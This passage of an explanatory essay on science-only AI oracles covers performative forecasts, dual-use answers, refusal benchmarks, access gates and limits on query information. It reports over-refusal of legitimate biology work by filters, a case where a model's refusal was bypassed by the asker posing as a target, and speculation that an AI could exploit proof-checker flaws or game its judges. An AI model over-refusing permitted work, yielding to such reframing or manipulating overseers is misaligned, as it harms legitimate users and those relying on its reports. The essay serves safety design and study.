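The empty set counts as one of the smaller sets and stands for giving no answer. A larger C has more parts for readers to act on, so enlarging it never removes a result from the right-hand side. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski then guarantees that a smallest set satisfying the condition exists, even if f has jumps. The oracle reports that set, so it has no choice about which answer to give.

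The vaccination example shows how to build the set. Without a forecast there is no campaign and the probability is 60%, so 60% goes into the set. Announcing 60% would start the campaign and lower the probability to 20%, so 20% goes in too. Announcing 20% would lead back to 60%, which is already in the set. If the oracle announces both numbers, the officials either start the campaign or they don't, so the result is again 20% or 60%. There are no more numbers to add, so the oracle reports "20% or 60%", which is correct even though no single number would be.

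For a question that isn't performative, the set contains only one value. If a compound has a 97% chance of melting below 100 °C, that probability stays the same whatever the oracle announces, and also if it announces nothing. The oracle therefore reports 97%, as an ordinary predictor would. The same procedure can handle both kinds of question, as long as the system correctly treats the melting point as unaffected by the announcement.

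When reactions vary smoothly, the smallest set can be a scatter of separate points, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. He proves that the interval runs from the probability with no answer to the self-consistent answer reached by repeated correction from there. The proof assumes that f is continuous and that announcing a higher number never lowers the probability of the event. It also assumes that announcing a range always leads to a probability within the span that announcing its individual numbers would produce. In the compound example, f meets its two conditions, and if investors react to ranges as the proof assumes, the answer is 20% to 40%.

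The epidemic example fails the test because a higher forecast lowers the probability. Another of Heitzig's results covers it if people treat a range as if it were its midpoint. The interval must then contain 60%, which is the probability when no forecast is given, and every value that repeated correction produces from it, which are 36%, then 45.6%, and so on towards 43%. The smallest interval containing all of these is 36% to 60%.

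His worked version of the startup example also breaks one of the assumptions. He supposes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide range pulls the result towards 0.4, the value when no answer is given. The result can therefore fall outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers. The smallest set then contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points up to 0.40. It includes the self-consistent answer 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because repeated corrections starting at 0.4 lead downwards.

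Heitzig also offers a variant that treats all the self-consistent answers alike by including them from the start. In this example, its answer is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. An investor might well turn the company down on the first version's answer but learn almost nothing from the variant's. Heitzig describes choosing between the two versions as a real modelling decision. The choice therefore moves from the oracle to its designers, who make it once, in advance.

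The method also loses precision when there is only one self-consistent forecast, and so no choice to remove. For the epidemic, that forecast is 43%, but Heitzig's interval runs from 36% to 60% because the set must always include what happens without an answer. A ministry can't tell from this interval whether the probability exceeds 50%.

### Where the knowledge of readers could come from

The table applies the three procedures to the two worked examples. The number in brackets is the probability of the event after people have read the answer, assuming they react to the midpoint of a range.

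| Procedure | Epidemic | Compound | What the system must know about readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as if unread | 60% (36%) | 20% (30%) | Nothing |
| Release a self-consistent number | 43% (43%) | 40% (40%) | Their reaction to every number it might release |
| Report the smallest interval | 36–60% (41%) | 20–40% (35%) | Their reaction to numbers, to ranges and to no answer |

Heitzig's method removes the choice of answer, but it requires knowing more about readers than finding a single number does. Readers' reactions to a range are probably harder to predict than their reactions to a single number, since some will look at the midpoint and others at the worst case.

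The reaction function has two parts: the chance of full hospitals with and without precautions, which epidemiology can estimate, and the chance that people take precautions after reading a given number, which depends on the readers. For a published forecast, a population model could estimate the second part. If a single official will decide what to do, the system needs a model of that official, unless the official has published a rule such as "we start the campaign at 50%". The system also needs information about whether anyone will publish the answer, which the query could include as a field.

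Learning from past outcomes how people react to a forecast is difficult, because each event shows only what followed the forecast they actually read. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. In the epidemic example, a forecast of 30% leads to a probability of 48% and a forecast of 40% leads to 44%. Researchers would need about 2,400 comparable outbreaks for each forecast to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference from outcomes alone, at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would have to rely on surveys, experiments or theories of how people behave, and a science-only design is meant to exclude that kind of knowledge.

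Questions that come up often are easier. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures that repeatedly adjust forecasts based on results end at or near a self-consistent answer. A city that publishes a daily smog forecast could correct it this way without modelling why residents leave their cars at home. The chemist's employer can't do this, because it will develop its compound only once.

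A system that can compute f can also find which announcement would produce a particular result. In the epidemic example, announcing 100% would cut the probability of full hospitals to 20%, the lowest any forecast can achieve. A ministry might be tempted to ask for that forecast, though people would probably stop believing it after a few false alarms. A counterfactual oracle has no information about which announcement would produce a given result.

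For many decisions, the system could forecast what would follow from each possible public response and leave the choice of response to its readers. It could report a 60% chance of full hospitals if people carry on as usual and a 20% chance if they take precautions. Both statements stay true whatever people do, and the system needs no model of the public to make them. This suits a ministry deciding whether to call for precautions. But a hospital manager deciding how many extra beds to rent needs to know how many patients will arrive. That number depends on how the public responds to the forecast, so the system must estimate that response or somebody must supply an estimate with the question.

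## When an answer could be used to do harm

A correct answer can help someone do harm. The chemist might ask which common liquids make her compound give off a poisonous gas, because she is writing a warning label. Someone who wants the gas could ask the same question in the same words. The correct answer is the same for both, so a system that knew nothing about them would have to treat them alike.

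A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of their actual purpose. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Ida Mattsson and colleagues describe asking the language model Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy. It declined, but when they wrote that a coworker might be planning to do this to them and asked what to expect, it listed the tactics with examples. Anyone who wants the list can therefore pose as the target. They also asked for an answer that would help only a sincere user, and the model suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. That advice seems more useful for defence than for attack, but it may help a real target less than the list would.

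### Advice that both sides can read

Mattsson and colleagues study this problem as a zero-sum game, in which an attacker gains exactly what a defender loses. Both players know the payoffs, but the game may be too large for them to solve. An AI that can solve it gives advice without knowing who will read it. A player's best strategy is the one with the best guaranteed result against any opponent, and it often mixes several options at random.

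They prove that the advice cannot have all of these properties:

- In every game, it lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it does not let the attacker work out his.
- It is public, meaning that both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can do any calculation the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. If the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can work it out too. A lemma shows that anyone who has the defender's best strategy can easily compute the attacker's. So advice that always helps the defender fully also always helps the attacker fully.

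An invented game illustrates the lemma. A customs laboratory can test each day's shipment for only one of two banned substances, X or Y, and a smuggler sends one of them. An undetected shipment of X does 3 points of harm to the public, and one of Y does 1. The laboratory does best to test for X on three days in four, chosen at random, and for Y on the rest, because the expected harm is then 0.75 points whichever substance the smuggler sends.

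A smuggler who learns this can see that X and Y do equal damage, so his best mixture includes both. He then needs the share q of X that makes the laboratory's two tests equally good. The laboratory would lose 1 − q a day by testing only for X and 3q a day by testing only for Y, and these losses are equal when q is 1/4.

With a thousand substances, the hard part would be identifying which ones belong in the mixture. An attacker can work this out from the published defence, because those substances do the most damage against it. This holds unless the game has coincidental ties, which almost no games have. The rest is a system of linear equations, which many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that finding the attacker's strategy from scratch doesn't speed up in the same way.

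That difference is fairly small, since an ordinary computer can do either calculation in a reasonable time. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game in which the difference is much larger. The defender divides resources of unequal strength between two targets. To choose his own strategy, the attacker needs to know whether the resources can be split into two groups of exactly equal total strength. The defender's best strategy reveals this, but nobody knows a fast way to work it out in general.

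However, the theorem measures harm by what the attacker can compute, and an attacker who can compute more doesn't always leave the defender worse off. If the laboratory had been testing for X and Y equally often, a smuggler who noticed would always have sent X, and the laboratory would have lost an average of 1.5 points a day. Public advice would halve that loss, even though it would also tell the smuggler his best strategy.

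### Telling both sides a fact, or part of one

Public advice can be worthless to the defender when it reveals a fact that neither side knew. Mattsson and colleagues give the example of a treasure in one of two equally likely places. Each player searches one place. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise they get 1/2 each.

Without advice, each player expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always searches the right place. Half the time the attacker guesses right and they share the treasure, and half the time she gets all of it, so she expects 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they always share the treasure and she expects 1/2 again.

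The AI can sometimes do better by announcing only part of what it knows. In another of their games, the state of the world is A, B, C or D with equal probability. The result depends only on whether the defender picks the right option in A and B, and only on whether the attacker does in C and D. If the AI always announces the state, each side wins half the time. If it announces A and B but gives the same empty message in C and D, the defender always wins in A and B and wins half the time in C and D. Overall, she wins 3/4 of the time, even though the attacker reads every message.

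An AI could sort facts by what people can do with them, without knowing who is asking, but only if some facts are useful mainly to one side. For example, knowing a poison's antidote mostly helps doctors, while knowing how to disguise its taste mostly helps poisoners. The sorting may still be difficult. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public disclosure is NP-hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

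Selective silence can also give information away. In a game that isn't zero-sum, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which she is, the attacker makes a minor attack and she gets 2 points. If an AI announces her strength whenever this helps her, she gets 3 when she is strong, because the announcement deters the attacker. When she is weak, the AI says nothing, so the attacker infers that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5.

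A refusal can leak information in the same way. If a system confirms that a hospital's software is secure whenever this is true, an attacker can infer from a refusal that the software is insecure. The system can avoid this leak by refusing all such questions, whatever the true answer.

### When the assumptions fail

Most scientific questions are not part of a zero-sum game. Nobody loses when the chemist learns how much of her compound dissolves in water. Even when some askers would misuse an answer, the loss may be larger or smaller than what everyone else gains. If h is the share of askers who would misuse it, a system should answer everybody when

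(1 − h) × benefit of an ordinary use > h × harm from a misuse

If one asker in 10,000 is malicious, the system should answer unless a misuse does about 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. Misusing a solubility figure would almost never do close to that much harm, but misusing instructions for making a virus spread more easily could do far more. To apply the rule, the system needs a population model of its askers and an estimate of the harm, but no information about the particular person. Scientist AI's guardrail similarly needs a probability of harm to compare with its tolerance.

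A system can also answer one player of the treasure game in private, so that the other still has to guess. The defender then expects 3/4 if she asked and 1/4 if the attacker did. If a share d of askers are defenders, answering everybody gives her an average of 1/4 + d/2, which is better than refusing everybody when d is more than half. Mattsson and colleagues accept that knowing how common each kind of user is would give an AI some situational awareness. Answering loses its advantage if both players ask, because private answers to both have the same effect as a public one.

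The treasure game also allows a rough comparison of what developers can do in practice. In the table, which uses invented figures, 60% of askers are defenders and the other player has to guess. The vague answer gives the right place 75% of the time. The access gate checks the asker and lets through 80% of defenders and 5% of attackers.

| Policy | Defender's average |
|---|---|
| Refuse everybody | 0.50 |
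| Give everybody a vague answer | 0.525 |
| Give everybody the full answer | 0.55 |
| Answer only those who pass the gate | 0.615 |
| Know exactly who is asking | 0.65 |

Even an imperfect gate provides most of the benefit of knowing who is asking. The vague answer does half as much good and half as much harm as the full one, so it is never the best choice in this game. Vagueness works better when the attacker needs more precision than the defender.

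### Refusing by topic

Refusing whole topics requires no information about the user. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a smaller AI system screens each request and sends the ones it flags to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company narrowed this filter, which cut diversions by about 85% in its tests. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

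The company's reason is that dangerous and beneficial research overlap. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked questions about isolating toxins would have blocked that work too.

Outside researchers have begun to measure how well such filters distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file revealed that the protein was a toxin.

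Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the systems were reacting to alarming words and not to the biology. The benchmark was designed to expose this weakness, so its legitimate tasks are full of words like "pathogen" and its hazardous ones are worded to avoid them. The figures therefore don't measure how often a typical biologist is refused.

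Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had examined the files. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before, though few cases got past the filters to be judged. Recognising a toxin from its sequence requires knowledge of biology but not of the user, so a science-only system could do it.

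A model can refuse often and still be poor at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions with a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous target protein. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. Each model was scored with Youden's J, the share of dangerous cases it refuses minus the share of harmless cases it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous cases.

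A model with a perfect score on this test could still hurt defenders. One of the prompts labelled dangerous asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which somebody designing a treatment might also start by asking for. Weidener and colleagues classify prompts by the target and its place on official lists, so they measure whether a model recognises a dangerous subject rather than a dangerous purpose.

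Better filters can block fewer of researchers' harmless questions. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that a filter trained on biomedical text blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while a general-purpose filter blocked 11.3%. The biomedical filter still caught 92% of hazardous requests that users had disguised as legitimate research. None of these benchmarks measures how much real research the refusals delay or prevent.

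### Answering less precisely

A system can also give everyone a weaker answer. Anthropic does a version of this when it sends flagged questions to the less capable model. Mattsson and colleagues suggest giving advice that is accurate only within some margin, or that includes some randomness, so that neither player can compute an exact best strategy. They expect commercial pressure against such advice, because developers train and sell models on how well they satisfy requests. They add that deliberately weak answers could amount to manipulating the user.

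Less precise answers work well when the part people need is harmless. A company that learns which version of a program has a security flaw can install the update, while an attacker still has to work out how to exploit the flaw. But security teams often need a working attack to check that a repair holds, so a less precise answer isn't enough for them. Nor is it enough for the chemist if she needs to know exactly how much gas her compound gives off to design the ventilation. If the system reduces precision, it should state the margin so that she doesn't mistake the figure for the best one available.

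### Checking the recipient outside the model

The theorem no longer applies if somebody finds out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users in advance, or encrypting the advice so only the defender can read it. They also consider having the AI ask questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker. An attacker can imitate a defender, so whether these questions work depends on what the AI can verify and how hard the imitation is.

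*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak, a programme in which OpenAI vets security workers before they ask questions and gives those it approves access at two levels, called Blue and Red. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations. In its internal test of advanced security requests, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests. With Blue access, which removes the filters around the model, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

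Approving users achieved very little by itself, because the model still refused their requests. OpenAI had to train a second model and give approved users access to it. The test also includes requests that the company wants to deny to most people, such as code for bypassing a computer's password protection, so the 1.5% figure does not measure how much legitimate work gets through.

OpenAI imposed tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber capability level it calls Critical. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) limits advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI says on its help page for Daybreak that an organisation with Blue approval is still subject to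 Astra's standard safeguards unless it also has Red approval.

OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. It has not said how often this happens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is better than its predecessor at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones.

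Applicants to access schemes for biology must provide similar proof. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution's mission. In 2025 Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand for access to models without its usual output filters, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and how well it protected information. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

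These schemes let a system act on facts about the recipient without the scientific component having to infer them. A developer using Daybreak sets the access level in the request's access_programs.cyber field, and OpenAI's software applies it only if the organisation has approval. Anthropic separates the scientific component from the access check more cleanly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos. The chemist's answer could come from the same calculation whether or not she is vetted, with separate software controlling whether she receives it.

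Developers don't always keep the two separate. OpenAI trained Astra itself to refuse more requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk, so the model presumably receives some signal about the account. The designers of a science-only system could leave that decision to the gate, but the gate would still hold a lot of personal information. OpenAI's monitoring of high-risk users already draws on more than one conversation. Such a record amounts to a model of the individual user, even if the scientific component can't see it.

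A gate also excludes legitimate researchers who lack the right institutional affiliation. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red. Belonging to an institution doesn't prove good intentions, either. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the company's claims about such misuse met some scepticism.

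How much this matters depends on how often malicious applicants pass. If one asker in 10,000 is malicious, the gate in the table would reduce that share to about one in 160,000 among the people who get an answer. If a misuse does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, that reduction would make answering worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. But if the malicious askers are working scientists who pass as often as their colleagues, the share stays at one in 10,000 and the gate gives no protection.

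## Restricting the form of the query

An access gate controls who receives an answer. Designers can also control what reaches the scientific component by restricting the form of the question. If the chemist can submit only a compound, a liquid, a temperature and a solid form, the component receives nothing about her employer or her plans. Several of the most successful AI systems in science already work this way.

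### Proteins, weather and proofs

AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence, a string of letters that each stand for an amino acid, and predicts the protein's three-dimensional structure, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. People decided almost everything else beforehand, including that the answer should be a structure, that the program would learn from structures biologists had already measured, and that a good prediction is one close to the measurement.

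Researchers test such programs every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), where entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2024 round, the best predictions for single proteins typically scored above 90 out of 100 for agreement with the measured structure. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that for most proteins this is about as close as the uncertainty of the measurements allows. The best entrant was an automatic server, although groups with human input had beaten the servers for much of CASP's history. Predictions for complexes of several proteins were good but less accurate. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, has since claimed that its own product is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test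 of how proteins bind other molecules.

To predict a protein complex, a program needs its stoichiometry, the number of copies of each protein in it. The organisers had always supplied this, but in the 2024 round they at first left it out of the formal query. For about 70% of the targets, many groups still worked it out, usually from related complexes. They did this using knowledge of proteins, without needing to know anything about whoever had posed the problem.

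A complete query can still get an answer to a slightly different question. One CASP16 target was a fragment of a viral protein, cut off partway through a region that normally folds as a unit. Most entrants predicted a long helix there, but in the measured structure that stretch folds back on itself. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the cut changed the shape and that current programs missed the change because they respond too little to such cuts. Knowing why somebody wanted the fragment would not have improved the predictions.

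Weather models start from the state of the atmosphere, described by quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at every point on a grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates this state by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. Its machine-learned model, AIFS, then calculates the state six hours later and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. People chose the variables, the grid and the training data. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes a training score for the version of AIFS that produces many possible forecasts at once. The score compares the whole spread of forecasts with what happened.

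AIFS forecasts from the state of the atmosphere, and its input contains nothing about the individual user. ECMWF (2026) reports that the second version, running since May 2026, forecasts waves substantially better than the centre's physics-based model, and snow cover better as well. However, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every forecast horizon examined, though statistical corrections removed much of the difference. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* also reports that some scores fell with the second version, especially in the Arctic.

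The evidence for hurricanes is stronger. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues found in the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) that the average of Google DeepMind's forecasts predicted storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season slightly better than the official US forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model was again ahead of all other public guidance in three ocean basins. These figures measure the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Cangialosi and colleagues also track how much forecasts change from one issue to the next, because people need a stable basis for their plans. Readers in general have this need, and a model's designers could include this stability in the score.

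A prover, a program that searches for proofs, takes a formal statement as input. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. In an example from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a and b are natural numbers, a = b, and the task is to prove that b = a. The prover proposes one step at a time, and Lean shows which goals remain after each step, until none are left. The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, then checks the finished proof. People have already fixed the rules of logic and, in a shared library called mathlib, the definitions of standard mathematical terms.

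DeepMind's AlphaProof combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible steps, as *Reap* (2026) describes. The search uses learned estimates of which step to try and how promising a partial proof looks. The reward for provers is typically just whether the proof is complete, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), so it contains almost no information about anyone's taste. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. A prover may fail to find a proof, but any answer it does give is easy to judge, because Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs unless Lean itself has a flaw.

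So a system can give excellent answers without modelling its users if people have already done the interpreting. They do this by choosing what counts as success and by preparing the input, such as ECMWF's grid or a statement in Lean (somebody still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant). The main failures also have scientific causes, which a better model of the user would not fix. Predictions of RNA structures are poor, probably because there are far fewer measured RNA structures to learn from, and physics-based forecasts sometimes beat learned ones.

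This interpreting can take very little effort once researchers in a field have agreed on what they want. For *AIFS-TC* (2026), a model of storm strength, one researcher described the scientific goal, the permitted data and the measure of skill in ordinary language, and a coding agent did everything else. The model's forecasts were competitive with the best operational ones. The agent had to understand the researcher's instructions, but the finished model receives only weather data. Few of the chemist's questions have a measure of skill that her whole field accepts, so these successes are weaker evidence about questions like "Is this compound worth developing?"

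### How much a query can reveal

When a query is all that reaches the component, information theory limits what it can learn about the person who sent it:

I(questioner; query) = H(query) − H(query | questioner) ≤ H(query) ≤ log₂ N

I is mutual information, H is entropy in bits, and N is the number of possible queries. No calculation the component performs on the query can raise the limit.

Suppose the chemist has to choose from a menu of 16 compounds, 8 liquids, 4 temperatures and 2 solid forms. That makes 1,024 possible queries, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, each carries at most 10 bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If everyone on Earth might be asking, a single query would on average leave about 8 million candidates. But four queries could carry 40 bits, enough in principle to identify the chemist, provided the component can link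 all four to the same person.

Shortening the menu is a weak defence. With only 32 entries, each query carries at most 5 bits, so passing 33 bits takes seven linked queries instead of four. The designers would give up 97% of the possible questions to gain three queries. If they keep the long menu but prevent the component from linking queries, it never has more than about 10 bits of information about the chemist to work with, even if she sends a thousand queries.

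The 40 bits are a maximum, and real queries usually carry less. Reaching it would require all the entries to be equally common and each of the four choices to give new information about the questioner. If the chemist works on one compound and otherwise picks her conditions at random, her queries reveal only the compound, which is at most 4 bits whether she sends one query or forty.

In other cases, the 10-bit limit understates the risk of identifying the questioner. The limit is an average over all queries, and a rare query can carry much more. An entry that people choose once in a million queries carries about 20 bits. If only one laboratory in the world works on a compound, a single question about it may identify that laboratory. The risk also depends on how many people could be asking. Telling 1,000 subscribers apart takes only about 10 bits, so one query to a service of that size might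 be enough.

The limit covers only what arrives with the query, not what the component learned in training. The word "aspirin" in a query gives very little information about the person who typed it. But a component trained on the whole chemical literature may have learned who works on aspirin and what they tend to overlook, in which case the query only has to select from what it learned.

### Six ways to restrict a query

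The restrictions below keep out different things and make different questions impossible. The last one limits the answer instead of the query, so it protects against a different danger.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What still gets through | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | Stated motives and tone | The subject, and messages hidden in the query | "Is this compound worth making?" |
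| Fixed menu | Anything not on the list | The choice of entry | New compounds and unusual conditions |
| No names or history | Direct identification | Rare subjects and personal habits of notation | "Which of my earlier samples should I repeat?" |
| No memory between queries | Links from one query to the next | Everything the person repeats each time | "And at 80 °C?" |
| Pooling many users' queries | Links through accounts and timing | Links through similar content | Urgent questions and long series of follow-ups |
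| Short outputs | Long messages to the reader | Everything in the query | Structures, proofs and explanations |

A formal language leaves users no place to explain their motives, but a query written in one can still be long enough to identify the user. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each letter of a protein sequence can carry up to 4.3 bits, and eight freely chosen letters could carry more than the 33 bits needed to identify one person. A user could even spell out "ALICE", since all five letters stand for amino acids. Lean statements can include comments and variable names, but software can delete the comments and standardize the names without changing the theorem. Software can't do the same to a protein sequence, because changing a letter changes the question.

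The input can also carry information about people that nobody meant to include. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that skips the usual estimate of the atmosphere's state and forecasts directly from about 30 hours of observations. Some of these come from ships and aircraft, so the input contains traces of where people are travelling. This hardly matters for weather, but it shows that people can remove information as well as add it when they prepare the input for a query.

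Restricting a component to formal mathematics protects the user only if the component's software is sound. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) calls such components domain-specific oracles and warns that a larger AI system could exploit their flaws to manipulate the user. For example, if a proof checker accepted a false theorem under rare conditions, a system that had detected the flaw could use it to "prove" any claim that served its goals.

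#### Answering the whole menu in advance

When queries must come from a fixed menu, the component can compute every answer before anybody asks. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* contains more than 260 million predicted structures. Identifying one chosen at random takes about 28 bits, but none of those bits reach AlphaFold, because it has already made the prediction. The website does receive them, but a biologist can avoid sending it her choice of protein by downloading the predictions for all human proteins, or for any of 47 other important organisms, and looking up the one she wants on her own computer.

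People still decide in advance what the component should calculate. In September 2026, EMBL-EBI announced more than 12,000 predicted complexes of viral proteins, as part of a collection for pandemic research. A component that received this list could infer what virologists as a group were worried about, which is knowledge of a population rather than of a user.

The database lacks anything that nobody thought to include. A company that designs a new antibody won't find it there and has to run the program. EMBL-EBI points such users to AlphaFold's open-source code, which lets them make the prediction themselves. They still have to give the program the sequence, but they don't have to send it to an outside service.

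The chemist could use a small version of the same method. If she requests all 64 values for her compound, covering every combination of liquid, temperature and solid form, her query names only the compound and carries 4 bits instead of 10. She then picks the value she needs from the list. The component has to calculate 63 values that she may never look at, which takes little computation for solubility but might take a lot if each value required a week-long simulation.

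#### Keeping queries apart

Removing names and past conversations from a query takes little effort and blocks the most direct identification, but the content can still identify the questioner. A chemist who always gives temperatures in Fahrenheit, or who asks about a compound that only her company makes, remains recognisable without a name.

A component without memory can't connect today's query with yesterday's, which is the main way it could gather the 33 bits needed to identify a person. Removing memory protects the questioner only if each query is short enough to reveal little by itself, so it works well with a short menu and poorly with free text. Suppose the chemist needs 200 bits to describe her project and 10 more for each question about it. Without memory, the component needs all 210 bits every time, which is far more than it takes to identify her.

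Some systems also change while they answer. AlphaProof can train further by reinforcement learning on the problem it is solving, so its network carries traces of the query afterwards. A designer who wants the system to keep no memory of a query therefore has to restore the original network before the next question, as well as delete the conversation.

Pooling deals with the links that surrounding software creates between queries, such as a shared user account. In the 2024 CASP round, AlphaFold 3 was available only through a website that allowed each account 20 jobs a day, so an account linked everything its owner had submitted. Software could instead collect queries from many users, remove the account names, shuffle the queries and pass them on at fixed times. If 100 people each sent four queries, the chance that three picked at random from the other 399 all came from the same person as a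 given query is about 1 in 10 million.

That calculation assumes that the queries are unrelated. A company might submit a receptor involved in asthma and then 40 versions of an antibody, each differing by a few amino acids. Shuffling hides the company's name, but anyone who saw the whole batch would group the 40 sequences and conclude that somebody was developing an asthma drug that acts on this receptor. The changes between versions might also show what the company was trying to improve.

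The component should therefore receive the pooled queries one at a time and keep nothing between them. Pooling without that rule could make matters worse, because a component that reads a whole batch at once can compare queries it would otherwise have received separately. Developers also have to be careful with stored queries, because later training the component on the 40 antibodies would reintroduce the series through the training data.

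Pooling also delays answers. If the software sends a batch each night, a chemist who needs ten answers, each depending on the one before, waits ten days. A hospital that needs to identify a toxin can't wait for the next batch. A service with few users has to wait longer to collect enough queries for the shuffling to hide anyone.

#### Short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter messages. Nobody knows that length, so the designers may have to set the limit much lower than they would like.

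Many useful scientific answers would fit. AIFS-TC, the storm model, limits its forecasts of maximum wind speed to between 5 and 200 knots. Rounded to whole knots, that leaves 196 possible answers, so a forecast takes less than 8 bits. A protein structure takes far more. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and recording each atom's three coordinates at 10 bits apiece takes about 72,000 bits.

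Links between answers cause problems, as links between queries do. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers and a safe limit of 5 bits per message. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but their answers might be two halves of a dangerous message. To prevent this, people have to check the first oracle's half and settle its reward before they run the second. A single oracle's reward must also depend only on its current question. Otherwise it could plan a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

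The chemist can meet this condition when her question splits into parts that she can test. She might ask which of 32 liquids dissolves her compound best, measure a few of them to confirm the answer, and only then ask which of 32 temperatures to use. A proof may be harder to divide, because the first half can look sensible without leading to a proof. Lean can check a complete proof of any length, but the oracle has to output the whole proof first.

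An oracle that gives short answers can still take long questions and may know a great deal about the people who ask them. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle picks from a list the research project most likely to succeed. People fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have done, even if their judgement is entirely subjective. The answer is only a few bits long, but the oracle can still choose the project its judges will like over the one that will produce the best science.

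Designers can't always shorten queries and answers together. When the chemist asks for all 64 solubilities, she reveals less about herself, but at 10 bits per value the answer grows from 10 bits to 640. The longer answer seems a small risk if the component only fills in a table of numbers that she can check by measurement. But if the designers fear that the component might be trying to influence her, they have more reason to keep the answer short and let the query reveal a little more about her.

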